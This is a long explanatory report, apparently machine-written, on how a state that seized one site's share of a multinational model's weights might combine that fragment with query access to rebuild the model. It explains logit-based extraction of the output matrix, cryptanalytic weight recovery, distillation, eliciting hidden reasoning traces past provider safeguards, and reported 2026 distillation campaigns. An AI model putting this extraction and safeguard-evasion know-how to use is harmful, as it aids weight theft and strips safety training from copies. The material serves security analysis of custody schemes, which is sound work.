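# Combining seized partial weights with query access to the full AI model

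## The seized fragment, the deployed model and the kinds of query access

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Whoever holds all the weights and knows how they fit together can run the model on their own machines and change it as they like. Developers therefore guard the weights and sell only access to the model, which customers use by sending text over the internet and getting text back. Usually one party holds the weights and others send queries, but when several countries train a model together, one party may end up with some of the weights and the ability to query the full model.

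### The scenario

Suppose four countries train one model together, and each hosts one site, a large data centre. No site stores all the weights. During training, the government of one country, the host state, seizes the site on its territory and copies the weights stored there, which are the fragment. The other partners restore the missing weights from a backup, finish training and serve the finished model, the deployed model, from the remaining sites. The host state is no longer part of the project, but it can still query the deployed model, directly or through a third party. How close do the fragment and the queries together bring it to possessing the full model? The answer may depend a good deal on how much time passed between the seizure, when the fragment was copied, and the completion of the deployed model.

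No public experiment tests this exact case, and multinational projects of this kind exist mainly as proposals. The nearest is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that its author presents as work in progress. It spreads the project's data centres over the founding member countries, with half in the United States, and gives the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches. It also encrypts the weights and gives each founding member a part, with decryption only if two thirds of them agree. The stated fear is that a host country, the United States in the note's example, takes full control of the data centres once the project has succeeded. Countries outside the project that agree to stop training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the model through an API, the interface through which programs send queries.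 The proposal therefore includes both divided weights and query access, but the divided weights are encrypted. Part of an encrypted file is of little use without the key, whereas a site that computes with its weights must have them in readable form somewhere in its hardware, so the seizure of a working site is the harder case.

Other proposals suggest a motive for seizing weights. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 5 per cent in the EU, and argues that mid-sized powers could build a competitive frontier model if they pooled their capacity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which sketches a US-led allied project, expects that member states may want the weights themselves, or at least want the model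 to run at several locations among them. Technical protection may not stop a determined host. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), drawing on earlier work on weight security, cautions that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the hidden state, and its length is the hidden size, H. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens (the attention step), then transforms each token's vector separately (the feed-forward step), and outputs a new hidden state of the same length. The layers nearest the input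 are the bottom layers, and those nearest the output are the top layers.

The output matrix comes after the last layer and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the final hidden state into logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The serving software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole model as softmax(W·g(p)), where p is the text so far, g(p) is the final hidden state and W is the output matrix.

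Each layer passes only hidden states to the next, so someone who holds a block of consecutive layers can run that block if they have suitable hidden states to feed into it. The boundary is where the fragment ends and the missing part begins.

The example model used here has 80 layers, a hidden size (H) of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which are within the range that Carlini and colleagues list for Meta's LLaMA models. In *GeoTrain*, a system for planning training over distant sites, Hoang, He and Goudarzi (2026) count about 12H² weights per layer, with 4H² for attention and 8H² for the feed-forward step. That gives 805 million weights per layer and 64 billion in all 80. The output matrix adds 262 million, as does the table that turns tokens into vectors. Real models of this shape often have somewhat larger feed-forward steps, so the example uses a round total of 70 billion. Four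 sites hold 20 layers each, or about 17.5 billion weights per site. At two bytes per weight, that is 35 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The first site also holds the token table, and the fourth holds the output matrix.

### What the seized site holds

Engineers choose how to divide a model among machines for speed, and the division determines which parts of the model a seizure yields. The example model uses pipeline parallelism, in which each site stores and runs a block of consecutive layers. *The Life of a Token* (2026) illustrates the method with GPT-3, splitting its 96 layers across eight processors, 12 to each. Hoang and his co-authors prefer this method for distant sites because data crosses the network only at the boundaries between blocks. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the example model would send 67 megabytes of hidden states across each boundary. During training, the same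 volume of gradients (the corrections used to update the model) would flow back. A 10-gigabit link carries 67 megabytes in about a twentieth of a second, plus the delay of the line. The Hoang team's planner gives larger blocks to faster machines, so a real consortium would probably not divide the model into four equal blocks. Their motivating example links seven processors, far fewer than a national data centre would have.

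Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, build a scheme on this layout, in which many parties train and serve one model and none ever holds all of it. They test it on models of 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Their setting includes several replicas of each block to guard against dropouts, and they point out that a participant who leaves and rejoins often enough could collect every block in turn. Similarly, a national site that keeps a backup of a neighbour's layers holds a larger fragment than its official share.

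Tensor parallelism instead gives each site a slice of every matrix. The sites must then combine partial results inside every layer before the next layer can start. The example model has 80 layers, so a single pass needs at least 80 exchanges. With a delay of 100 milliseconds between countries, that adds at least eight seconds of waiting, compared with 0.3 seconds for the three boundaries between layer blocks. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep the slices within one building. A country would hold a slice mainly if a custody agreement divided the finished weights this way, and the host state could not compute the full output of even one layer from its slice alone.

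A third layout, available only for some model designs, divides a model's experts among sites. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion weights for the Pro version of its V4 model, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token; the example model is much smaller and simpler. Experts can hold nearly all of a model's weights. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model in which they hold 29.8 of 31.7 billion, with 128 routed experts in each of 23 layers and six of them active per token. If four sites shared those experts equally, each would hold 32 per layer, about 7.3 billion weights. If the router also spread tokens evenly, the seized site would hold all six experts that a token needs in a given layer about once in 6,000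 cases.

Experts also suit a consortium because a country could contribute one without handing over its data. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes experts that different data owners train separately and then merge. In *DiPaCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024) train a modular model that never needs to be assembled in one place. Each of its 256 workers trains one path through the modules, and a path of 150 million weights works by itself as a small language model. A host state that seized a path could use it immediately, though it would be far weaker than the whole model.

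In ordinary data-parallel training, each site trains its own full copy of the model on different data, and the sites merge their updates. Whoever seizes such a site has the whole model as it stood that day and needs no queries to fill gaps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a recent version of this method. Its "fragments" are pieces of the model that the sites synchronise in turn, and each cluster still keeps a complete copy. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This is awkward for designers of shared custody, because a well-demonstrated way to train over long distances does nothing to protect the model from a site's host. They have to choose partial custody deliberately, and it may well slow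 training.

A host state that seizes a layer block gets more than its weights. According to Hoang and colleagues, a training site stores four numbers for every weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages that the training algorithm needs. The site will also have the software that runs the block. We can reasonably assume that the host state knows the architecture of the missing layers and lacks only their weights.

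### What queries return, and to whom

Query access ranges from the ordinary chat window to a view of the model's internal values.

| Query access | What comes back in the example model | Who could plausibly have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | One token out of 32,000 at each step, at most 15 bits | Any customer |
| Top probabilities | The chosen token, plus the probabilities of perhaps 20 likely tokens | Customers of some services |
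| All logits | 32,000 scores at each step | A consortium member with testing rights; the operator of the site with the output matrix |
| Fine-tuning service | Answers from a version trained further on the user's own data | Customers, where the owners sell it; a consortium member |
| Hidden states at a boundary | 8,192 numbers for every token | The operator of a site that still takes part in serving |

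Commercial practice moves back and forth between the first two rows. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns the logarithm of each chosen token's probability and those of up to five likely alternatives; the limit later rose to 20. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* on OpenAI's developer forum, users have since reported that the company's reasoning models do not offer the option. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that a request for 20 alternatives works on GPT-5.4 but fails on GPT-5.4-mini. These are customers' observations and can go out of date within weeks. A host state can therefore plan on receiving text and treat probabilities as an extra that the owners can withdraw.

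Full logits are rarer, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned them. But they showed that if a service reveals top probabilities and lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, users can recover the full logits indirectly, and from them the output matrix. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

A consortium member might negotiate for more access than a customer gets. The literature on outside safety testing is the closest guide to what it could ask for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box access (some internal values, such as log-probabilities or hidden states) and white-box access (everything, including gradients and fine-tuning). Outside testers mostly get black-box access. The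 paper argues that they should have more, but concedes that wider access makes reverse engineering and weight theft easier unless safeguards accompany it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) proposes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights, though this looks less safe when the tester already has a quarter of them.

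The order of the rows is approximate. A fine-tuning service that returns only text doesn't provide logits, but it lets the user modify the model and see how its answers change. Both works on testing classify fine-tuning as white-box access, though a commercial service can sell it without exposing any weights.

Only an operator that helps serve the model can see its hidden states. When the deployed model runs as a chain of layer blocks, each operator receives hidden states from the block below and sends new ones to the block above, including those for any text it has submitted itself. A host state that openly seizes its site loses this access as soon as the partners route around it. It would keep access if it copied the weights secretly and went on serving, or if the operator of another site cooperated. An assessment of a custody scheme should therefore cover covert copying as well as open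 seizure, because covert copying leaves the host state with the richest query access.

### Three grades of copy and a baseline

"Copying the model" can mean several things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates the goals by difficulty. For many kinds of network, queries alone cannot produce an exact copy, meaning one with the same weights, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In a simple network, for example, doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it changes no output, and neither does reordering the neurons within a layer. The host state has an exact copy of its own fragment as of the day of the seizure, but it is uncertain how close a copy it can make of the rest.

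A functional copy gives the same outputs as the original on all inputs, whatever its weights. No finite set of queries can confirm this for a large model, and Jagielski and colleagues show that the check is, in general, computationally intractable even with access to both sets of weights. Researchers therefore settle for fidelity, the rate at which the two models agree on a chosen range of inputs. A copy may agree almost perfectly on everyday text but less often on other inputs. The easiest goal is a task-level copy, which scores about as well as the original on chosen tasks but may make quite different mistakes.

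The grade of copy the host state needs depends on its purpose. A task-level copy is enough if it wants a capable system for its own ministries, but it needs something close to a functional copy if it wants to study the deployed model for weaknesses it could exploit when other people use that model.

Whatever the grade, part of the result could have been achieved without the seizure. Any state with a budget and an account can train its own model on the deployed model's answers, a method known as distillation. That result is the queries-only baseline, and the fragment's value is the improvement over it. A fair comparison gives the attackers with and without the fragment the same computing power, the same number of queries and the same publicly available models to start from. A convenient measure, from Long and colleagues, is the compute needed to produce an equally good model divided by the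 compute that trained the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this ratio is 0.30 with queries alone and 0.25 with queries and 20 seized layers. The host state then produces its copy using a quarter of the original compute, but the seizure saved only a twentieth of the original compute.

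## Recovering exact weights from queries alone

An attacker with the right kind of query access can calculate some of the deployed model's weights without seizing anything, so those weights belong to the queries-only baseline. So far, researchers have recovered only the output matrix from commercial language models this way.

### How the output matrix leaks

The simplest case is a service that returns all logits. For each prompt, the example model returns 32,000 logits, which it computes by multiplying the output matrix W by a final hidden state of 8,192 numbers. Each logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of W's 8,192 columns, with the hidden state's entries as coefficients, so all the logit vectors lie in an 8,192-dimensional subspace of the 32,000-dimensional space.

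Carlini and colleagues built their attack on this fact. They sent random prompts, somewhat more of them than the hidden size, and set the resulting logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then

Q = W·H

where H, in this equation only, is the matrix of final hidden states, with one column per prompt. The attacker sees Q and neither of its factors. In the example model, each of the first 8,192 prompts adds a new direction to Q. After that every new logit vector is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent directions stops growing. The number at which it stops is the hidden size.

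Rounding errors blur this slightly by adding faint directions, so the attackers used singular value decomposition, which rewrites Q as U·Σ·Vᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, and the diagonal matrix Σ records how strongly the data vary along each. The values for real directions are much larger than those for rounding errors, so the hidden size is the number of values before the steepest drop. LLaMA 65B has the same hidden size as the example model, 8,192, and the method recovered it to within two. For GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is nominally 768, the method gave 757 because the model uses only 757 directions at its usual precision.

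The same calculation yields the matrix. Once the attacker drops the tiny values, U·Σ has the same shape as W and spans the same subspace, so U·Σ = W·G for some square matrix G, which has 8,192 rows and columns in the example model. To check their result on LLaMA 65B, Carlini and colleagues used the true W to find the best-fitting G. The typical error per weight was then 0.00005, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

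A real attacker doesn't have the true W and so cannot find G. Carlini and colleagues prove that more queries would not help. Suppose someone multiplies every layer's contribution to the hidden state by an invertible matrix S, adjusts every layer to undo S when it reads the hidden state, and replaces W with W·S⁻¹. The hidden states and output matrix change, but the logits stay the same for every possible prompt, so no set of queries can distinguish the new model from the original. Real transformers also rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each layer reads it. The proof still holds for them, but S can only be a rotation or reflection, since these preserve length. This restriction removes about half the ambiguity, though the attackers' only efficient method recovers W up to an arbitrary invertible matrix.

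In the example model, G contains 67 million unknown numbers, about a quarter as many as the 262 million in W. The attacker has learned the output matrix in an unknown coordinate system. This is enough to determine which combinations of logits the model can produce, but the attacker can't combine the recovered matrix with a separately obtained layer without knowing G. Production models often store their weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that this might help in principle, since only one choice of G would give properly rounded numbers. Finding it is NP-hard in general, which means no known efficient method works in every case.

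### What the attack cost, and what services show now

Commercial services did not return full logits, so Carlini and colleagues rebuilt them from the top five log-probabilities that OpenAI's service returned. The service let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, and they used this to raise four tokens at a time into the top five. Comparing these with the token the model normally ranked first gave them four logits per query. On the example model, this would take 8,000 queries for each prompt and about 66 million for the whole matrix. The queries can be very short, which reduces the total cost.

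"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) reports tests of its method, with OpenAI's permission, on five models the company was selling on 1 January 2024. The researchers recovered the output matrix of ada for about $4 and that of babbage for about $12. This gave hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they measured only the hidden size and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish it. They estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost up to $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

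Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same subspace independently. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Their published figure of 4,096 is an informed guess, based on designers' preference for powers of two and the fact that corrupted outputs would raise the count. They also showed that the subspace identifies a model. Outputs from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of neighbouring checkpoints. A user who can obtain full logits can therefore tell when the owners have changed the output matrix.

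OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed was to forbid queries that both use a bias and ask for log-probabilities, because combining the two makes the attack about ten times cheaper. But the attack also works with a bias alone. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can adjust the biases until another token overtakes it, and the size of the adjustment gives the difference between their logits. The best such method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 with log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency for protection. They also pointed out that this protection lasts only until someone finds the subspace and publishes it, after which other users need far fewer queries to reconstruct a full output. They knew of no method that works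 on a service without a bias option.

By 2026, APIs usually show more scores per prompt, but still for only a small part of the vocabulary. *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study of what logits reveal about a model's input, treats the top 20 as what an outsider can see through a standard API. Without a bias option, 20 scores per prompt are almost useless for this attack, which needs at least as many logits per prompt as the hidden size. If the hidden size is 8,192, practically any output matrix could produce the same 20 scores from some hidden state. Whether a service is still vulnerable therefore depends mainly on whether it accepts biases. A consortium member whose testing rights include full logits would need roughly 8,200 queries, one for each prompt, whereas a customer of the old OpenAI service would have needed 66 million.

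Even complete success would recover only the 262 million weights of the output matrix, about 0.4 per cent of the example model's 70 billion. The hidden size may be more useful than the matrix to an outside competitor, because it gives a rough idea of the whole model's size, but a host state that has seized a site already knows it. If the state seized the fourth site, it also has the output matrix as it stood on the day of the seizure, so it does not need to work out G.

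### Exact extraction of small ReLU networks

The decomposition works because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication, unlike the layers below it. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to any of those layers. The known methods for recovering deep layers exactly come from separate research on much simpler networks, whose neurons all apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

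A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If the input moves along a straight line, the output also follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, where it bends. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) names this local linearity as a key reason extraction is feasible. Each bend carries information about the weights of the neuron that caused it.

Suppose an attacker has found an input where the single-neuron network f = 3·max(2x₁ − x₂, 0) bends. Moving through that point in the direction of x₁ changes the slope by 6, and moving in the direction of x₂ changes it by 3, so the weights' magnitudes are in the ratio 2 to 1. Moving in both directions at once changes the slope by 3. If the weights had the same sign, the change would be 9, so they must have opposite signs. The attacker now knows the weights up to a common factor, which cryptographers call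 the neuron's signature. The size of that factor doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. Its sign does matter, because it determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active, and finding it takes a separate step. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attack repeats this for each neuron in the first layer, then peels off that layer and treats the second as the new first layer.

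By 2020, Jagielski and colleagues, among others, had extracted networks with one or two hidden layers. That year Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published a method that in theory works at any depth. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the method took exponential time to find the signs and in practice failed beyond the third layer. Canales-Martínez and co-authors removed the exponential step in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) and applied their method to a network with 1.2 million weights. But Liu and colleagues note that these experiments took the signatures as already known, and that the existing way of finding signatures did not work at that depth. They repaired this step and reported the first complete extraction of a deep network in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic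 Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, extracted trained networks while seeing only the predicted class.

| Extraction | Hidden layers | Weights | What the attacker saw or already knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Three at most | 100,000 | Full numerical outputs |
| Canales-Martínez and co-authors, 2023 | 8 of 256 neurons | 1.2 million | Full numerical outputs, and the signatures |
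| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 8 of 8 neurons | About 25,000 | Full numerical outputs |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 or 6 of 16 neurons | About 14,000, assuming full-size images | Predicted class only |

The largest fully connected network extracted from queries alone therefore still seems to be the one from 2020, which has about 100,000 weights. The example model is 700,000 times larger. The record may be higher for convolutional networks, which process images. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites layer-by-layer extraction of fairly deep ones. The paper's own contribution, like that of Shen and colleagues, is to recover the architecture along with the weights. That hardly matters to a host state, which can read the architecture from the seized software.

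Depth increases the number of queries needed more than size does. The 2020 attack used about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight. The eight-layer attack, on a network trained to classify small photographs, used about 930 million, or about 37,000 per weight, and ran for 19 hours on a desktop processor. It recovered 99.9 per cent of the weights that affect the output, but this figure overstates its success because the first and easiest layer holds 98 per cent of all the weights. On a stricter measure, the share of possible inputs for which the attack recovered every weight that mattered, it scored 73 per cent. On a network trained on handwritten digits with twice the width, 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer. The copies made by Ito and colleagues agree with the originals on over 98 per cent of inputs, but those inputs were random noise and not the images for which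 the networks were trained.

### Five obstacles in language models

Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why these methods do not carry over to production language models. Two years of further work have weakened some of them.

The ReLU attacks change an input by tiny amounts and observe the slope of the output. A customer still cannot do this with a language model, because its inputs are tokens and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Model size and numerical precision also remain obstacles. The ReLU attacks assume outputs computed with 64-bit arithmetic, and even then, rounding errors that build up from layer to layer are the main thing that stops the eight-layer attack from going deeper. Production models may calculate with 16 or 8 bits.

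The remaining two obstacles concern the model's components. Language models use activation functions other than ReLU, and many of these are smooth, with no sharp bend for an attack to find. Researchers have adapted the attacks to some other functions, but only in small networks. Transformers also contain attention, normalisation and residual connections (which add each layer's output to its input), and the older attacks could handle none of these. Theory has advanced furthest on attention.

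*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. The simplified head it studies has a matrix that decides how much attention each token gets and a vector that turns the result into one output number. If the input is a single token, that token gets all the attention, so the output depends only on the vector. Each such query can reveal one entry of the vector, so the number of queries needed to recover it equals the hidden size. With two tokens, the division of attention follows an S-shaped curve, which the attacker can invert to turn each answer into one linear equation in the unknown matrix. The total is roughly the square of the hidden size, or 67 million queries for the example model.

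Real models have many heads per layer and add up their outputs, which makes each head's contribution harder to isolate. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that different settings of several heads can produce identical outputs, so exact recovery is impossible in general. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, avoid this problem by merging heads that queries cannot distinguish. They repeat one token a varying number of times and use the changes in the output to separate the heads' contributions. For a layer with 64 heads at the example model's width, their formula gives about 17 billion queries. They extend the method to a complete one-layer transformer under additional conditions. However, if two heads are nearly alike, small errors in the outputs can become large errors in the recovered weights.

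Both results assume that the attacker can feed in any vector and read the layer's output directly. A customer can do neither. An operator that still helps to serve the model comes closer to meeting this assumption, because it passes hidden states to the next site and could in principle choose them freely. But the next site in the example model runs 20 layers, and no published method covers even two stacked transformer layers.

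Cryptographers have also begun to combine exact recovery with ordinary training. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) starts from partly recovered weights, assembles them into a complete network and trains it on the target's answers while protecting the recovered weights from change. A host state that built a copy around its fragment would be doing something similar. The experiments used privileged information about the target to set the starting weights, so they do not show that queries alone are enough. The paper calls the method "assisted extraction" for this reason.

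## Copying a model's behaviour by distillation from its answers

In distillation, the method behind the queries-only baseline, the attacker trains a second model, the student, until it answers much as the original model, the teacher, does. The attacker does not try to find the teacher's weights.

### Training on text and on probabilities

The attacker picks a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. The student then processes each prompt with the teacher's answer and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which measures the difference between these probabilities and the teacher's output. The form of the loss depends on what the service returns.

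With text only, the loss for each token is the cross-entropy

L = −log q(y)

where y is the token that the teacher wrote and q(y) is the probability that the student gave it. The loss is zero if the student was certain of that token, and it grows without limit as q(y) approaches zero. A service that returns all the teacher's probabilities allows a fuller comparison, the Kullback-Leibler divergence

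D = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero only when the two models give the same probability to every token.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The divergence is 0.07 in natural logarithms, and a training step on it moves the student towards the teacher by raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third. With text only, the attacker sees a single sampled token. One time in ten it will be the third, and the training step then raises a probability that was already too high. These errors cancel out over many samples, because the average text loss equals the divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. Both losses therefore favour the same student, but training on text is noisier. The attacker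 would need about 900 text answers to the same prompt to estimate the third token's probability as 0.1, give or take 0.01, whereas one answer with probabilities gives the exact figure.

The practical advantage is smaller than this suggests. A student learns from similar passages across many prompts, so there is no need to repeat one prompt 900 times. Where the teacher is almost certain of the next token, the text alone reveals nearly all the information in the teacher's probabilities.

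Both losses train the student on text that the teacher wrote, but once the student works alone, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. One remedy is to let the student write and have the teacher judge the result. If the attacker can see the teacher's probabilities, the teacher can score each token that the student wrote. If the attacker sees only text, they can ask the teacher to grade the whole answer and use the grade as a reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns high rewards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using its Claude models as graders in this way. OpenAI described a similar shift in a letter to a committee of the US Congress dated 12 February 2026. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese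 firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese developers now combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

Much distillation is done on a much smaller scale, and some of it is public. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story from November 2026, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In another, from February 2026, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model on the plans. Both projects started with a model that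 was already trained. Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as the example model and could already write, translate and program, so the teacher's answers only had to add to its skills.

### A small transformer copied through its logits

In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) combined distillation with the attack on the output matrix. They used fewer than 10,000 queries to collect top logits from a six-layer teacher model and recovered its output matrix by singular value decomposition. They then trained student models on a public dataset to imitate the rest of the teacher. The whole attack took less than 24 hours of GPU time.

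The larger student had six layers, like the teacher. It reproduced 97.6 per cent of the geometry of the teacher's hidden states, which roughly means that texts with similar representations in the teacher also have similar representations in the student. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 7.31 per cent higher than the teacher's. A student with four layers had 18.1 per cent fewer weights, ran 17.1 per cent faster and performed comparably.

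The student matches its teacher closely, but the teacher is very small. If leaving out two layers saves 18.1 per cent of the weights, all six layers hold only about 54 per cent, and most of the rest must be in the token table and the output matrix. In the example model, those two matrices hold less than 1 per cent of the weights. The first stage of the attack therefore gave Gharami and colleagues a sizeable part of their teacher, but it would recover almost none of a large model's weights. Training a student in the same way without the recovered matrix would show how much that stage contributed.

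The teacher may also have been a poor language model. Gharami and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood of 7.58 for the student. If that is the usual average per token in natural logarithms, the student was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2,000 equally likely tokens, and the teacher was hardly better. Such a teacher is probably much easier to match than one that writes and reasons well.

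### How close students come to large teachers

There is less published evidence for large models, and it is mostly qualitative. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) briefly review earlier attempts to distil capabilities through queries in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, and conclude that the students typically perform significantly worse than their teachers. Reuters likewise reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that is cheaper to run. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) seems to make a stronger claim, citing earlier work as showing that pairs of instructions and answers are enough to clone a high-capacity model. The disagreement is probably about the word "clone", since a student that does well on the tasks its makers tested is only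 a task-level copy.

Some of the gap comes from the method itself. Distillation doesn't transfer obscure facts that no prompt called for, and a smaller student may not have room for all the teacher's knowledge. Reasoning seems to transfer more easily than facts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, mentions internal research in which distillation brought significant gains in coding, logical reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges (each a request and the model's response) than Chinese firms had collected. Anthropic also found that a student could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no figures for either finding, and it has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous. The claim is still plausible, because general problem-solving habits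 are useful in many fields.

Students do not reliably inherit the teacher's safety training. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from it. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* reports that safety behaviour collapsed when a medical model was distilled into a student with a different architecture, using only harmless questions. A student can therefore resemble its teacher on ordinary questions but differ sharply on harmful ones, which makes it a poor stand-in for finding weaknesses in the deployed model's safeguards.

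### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, while the reasoning trace behind it may run to thousands of tokens and show which steps the teacher tried and where it corrected itself. This makes traces excellent training material, so providers often withhold them or show only a summary.

Attackers have responded by getting the model to write its reasoning into the visible answer. According to Anthropic's September report, operators linked to Alibaba did this by adding a fixed instruction to every request, and turned the results into training data for three versions of the Qwen models. Another lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A safeguard that blocks nearly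 every attempt is therefore of limited use against attackers who can find the techniques that work and reuse them.

A reasoning trace obtained this way may not match what the model did internally. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which produces a reconstruction at best. This may not matter much for training, as long as the steps are sound and lead to the right answer.

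Hiding the reasoning trace should matter least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The student can make many attempts and learn from those that succeed, so the teacher needs to supply only problems or final answers. Researchers are also trying to distil reasoning from models that show no trace, as in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). In a multinational project, the trace might not be hidden from a partner, whose testing rights could well include access to the raw reasoning.

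### The campaigns that companies reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax, and said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

The later figures are much larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic, in a 10 June letter to two US senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators linked to Alibaba. The September report names seven Chinese labs and calls Alibaba's campaign the largest Anthropic has measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026),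 a Spanish-language summary of the report, gives totals for three of the other labs.

| Accused firm | Period | Exchanges | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | eWeek, on Anthropic's letter |
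| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Infobae, on the September report |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Infobae, on the September report |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Infobae, on the September report |

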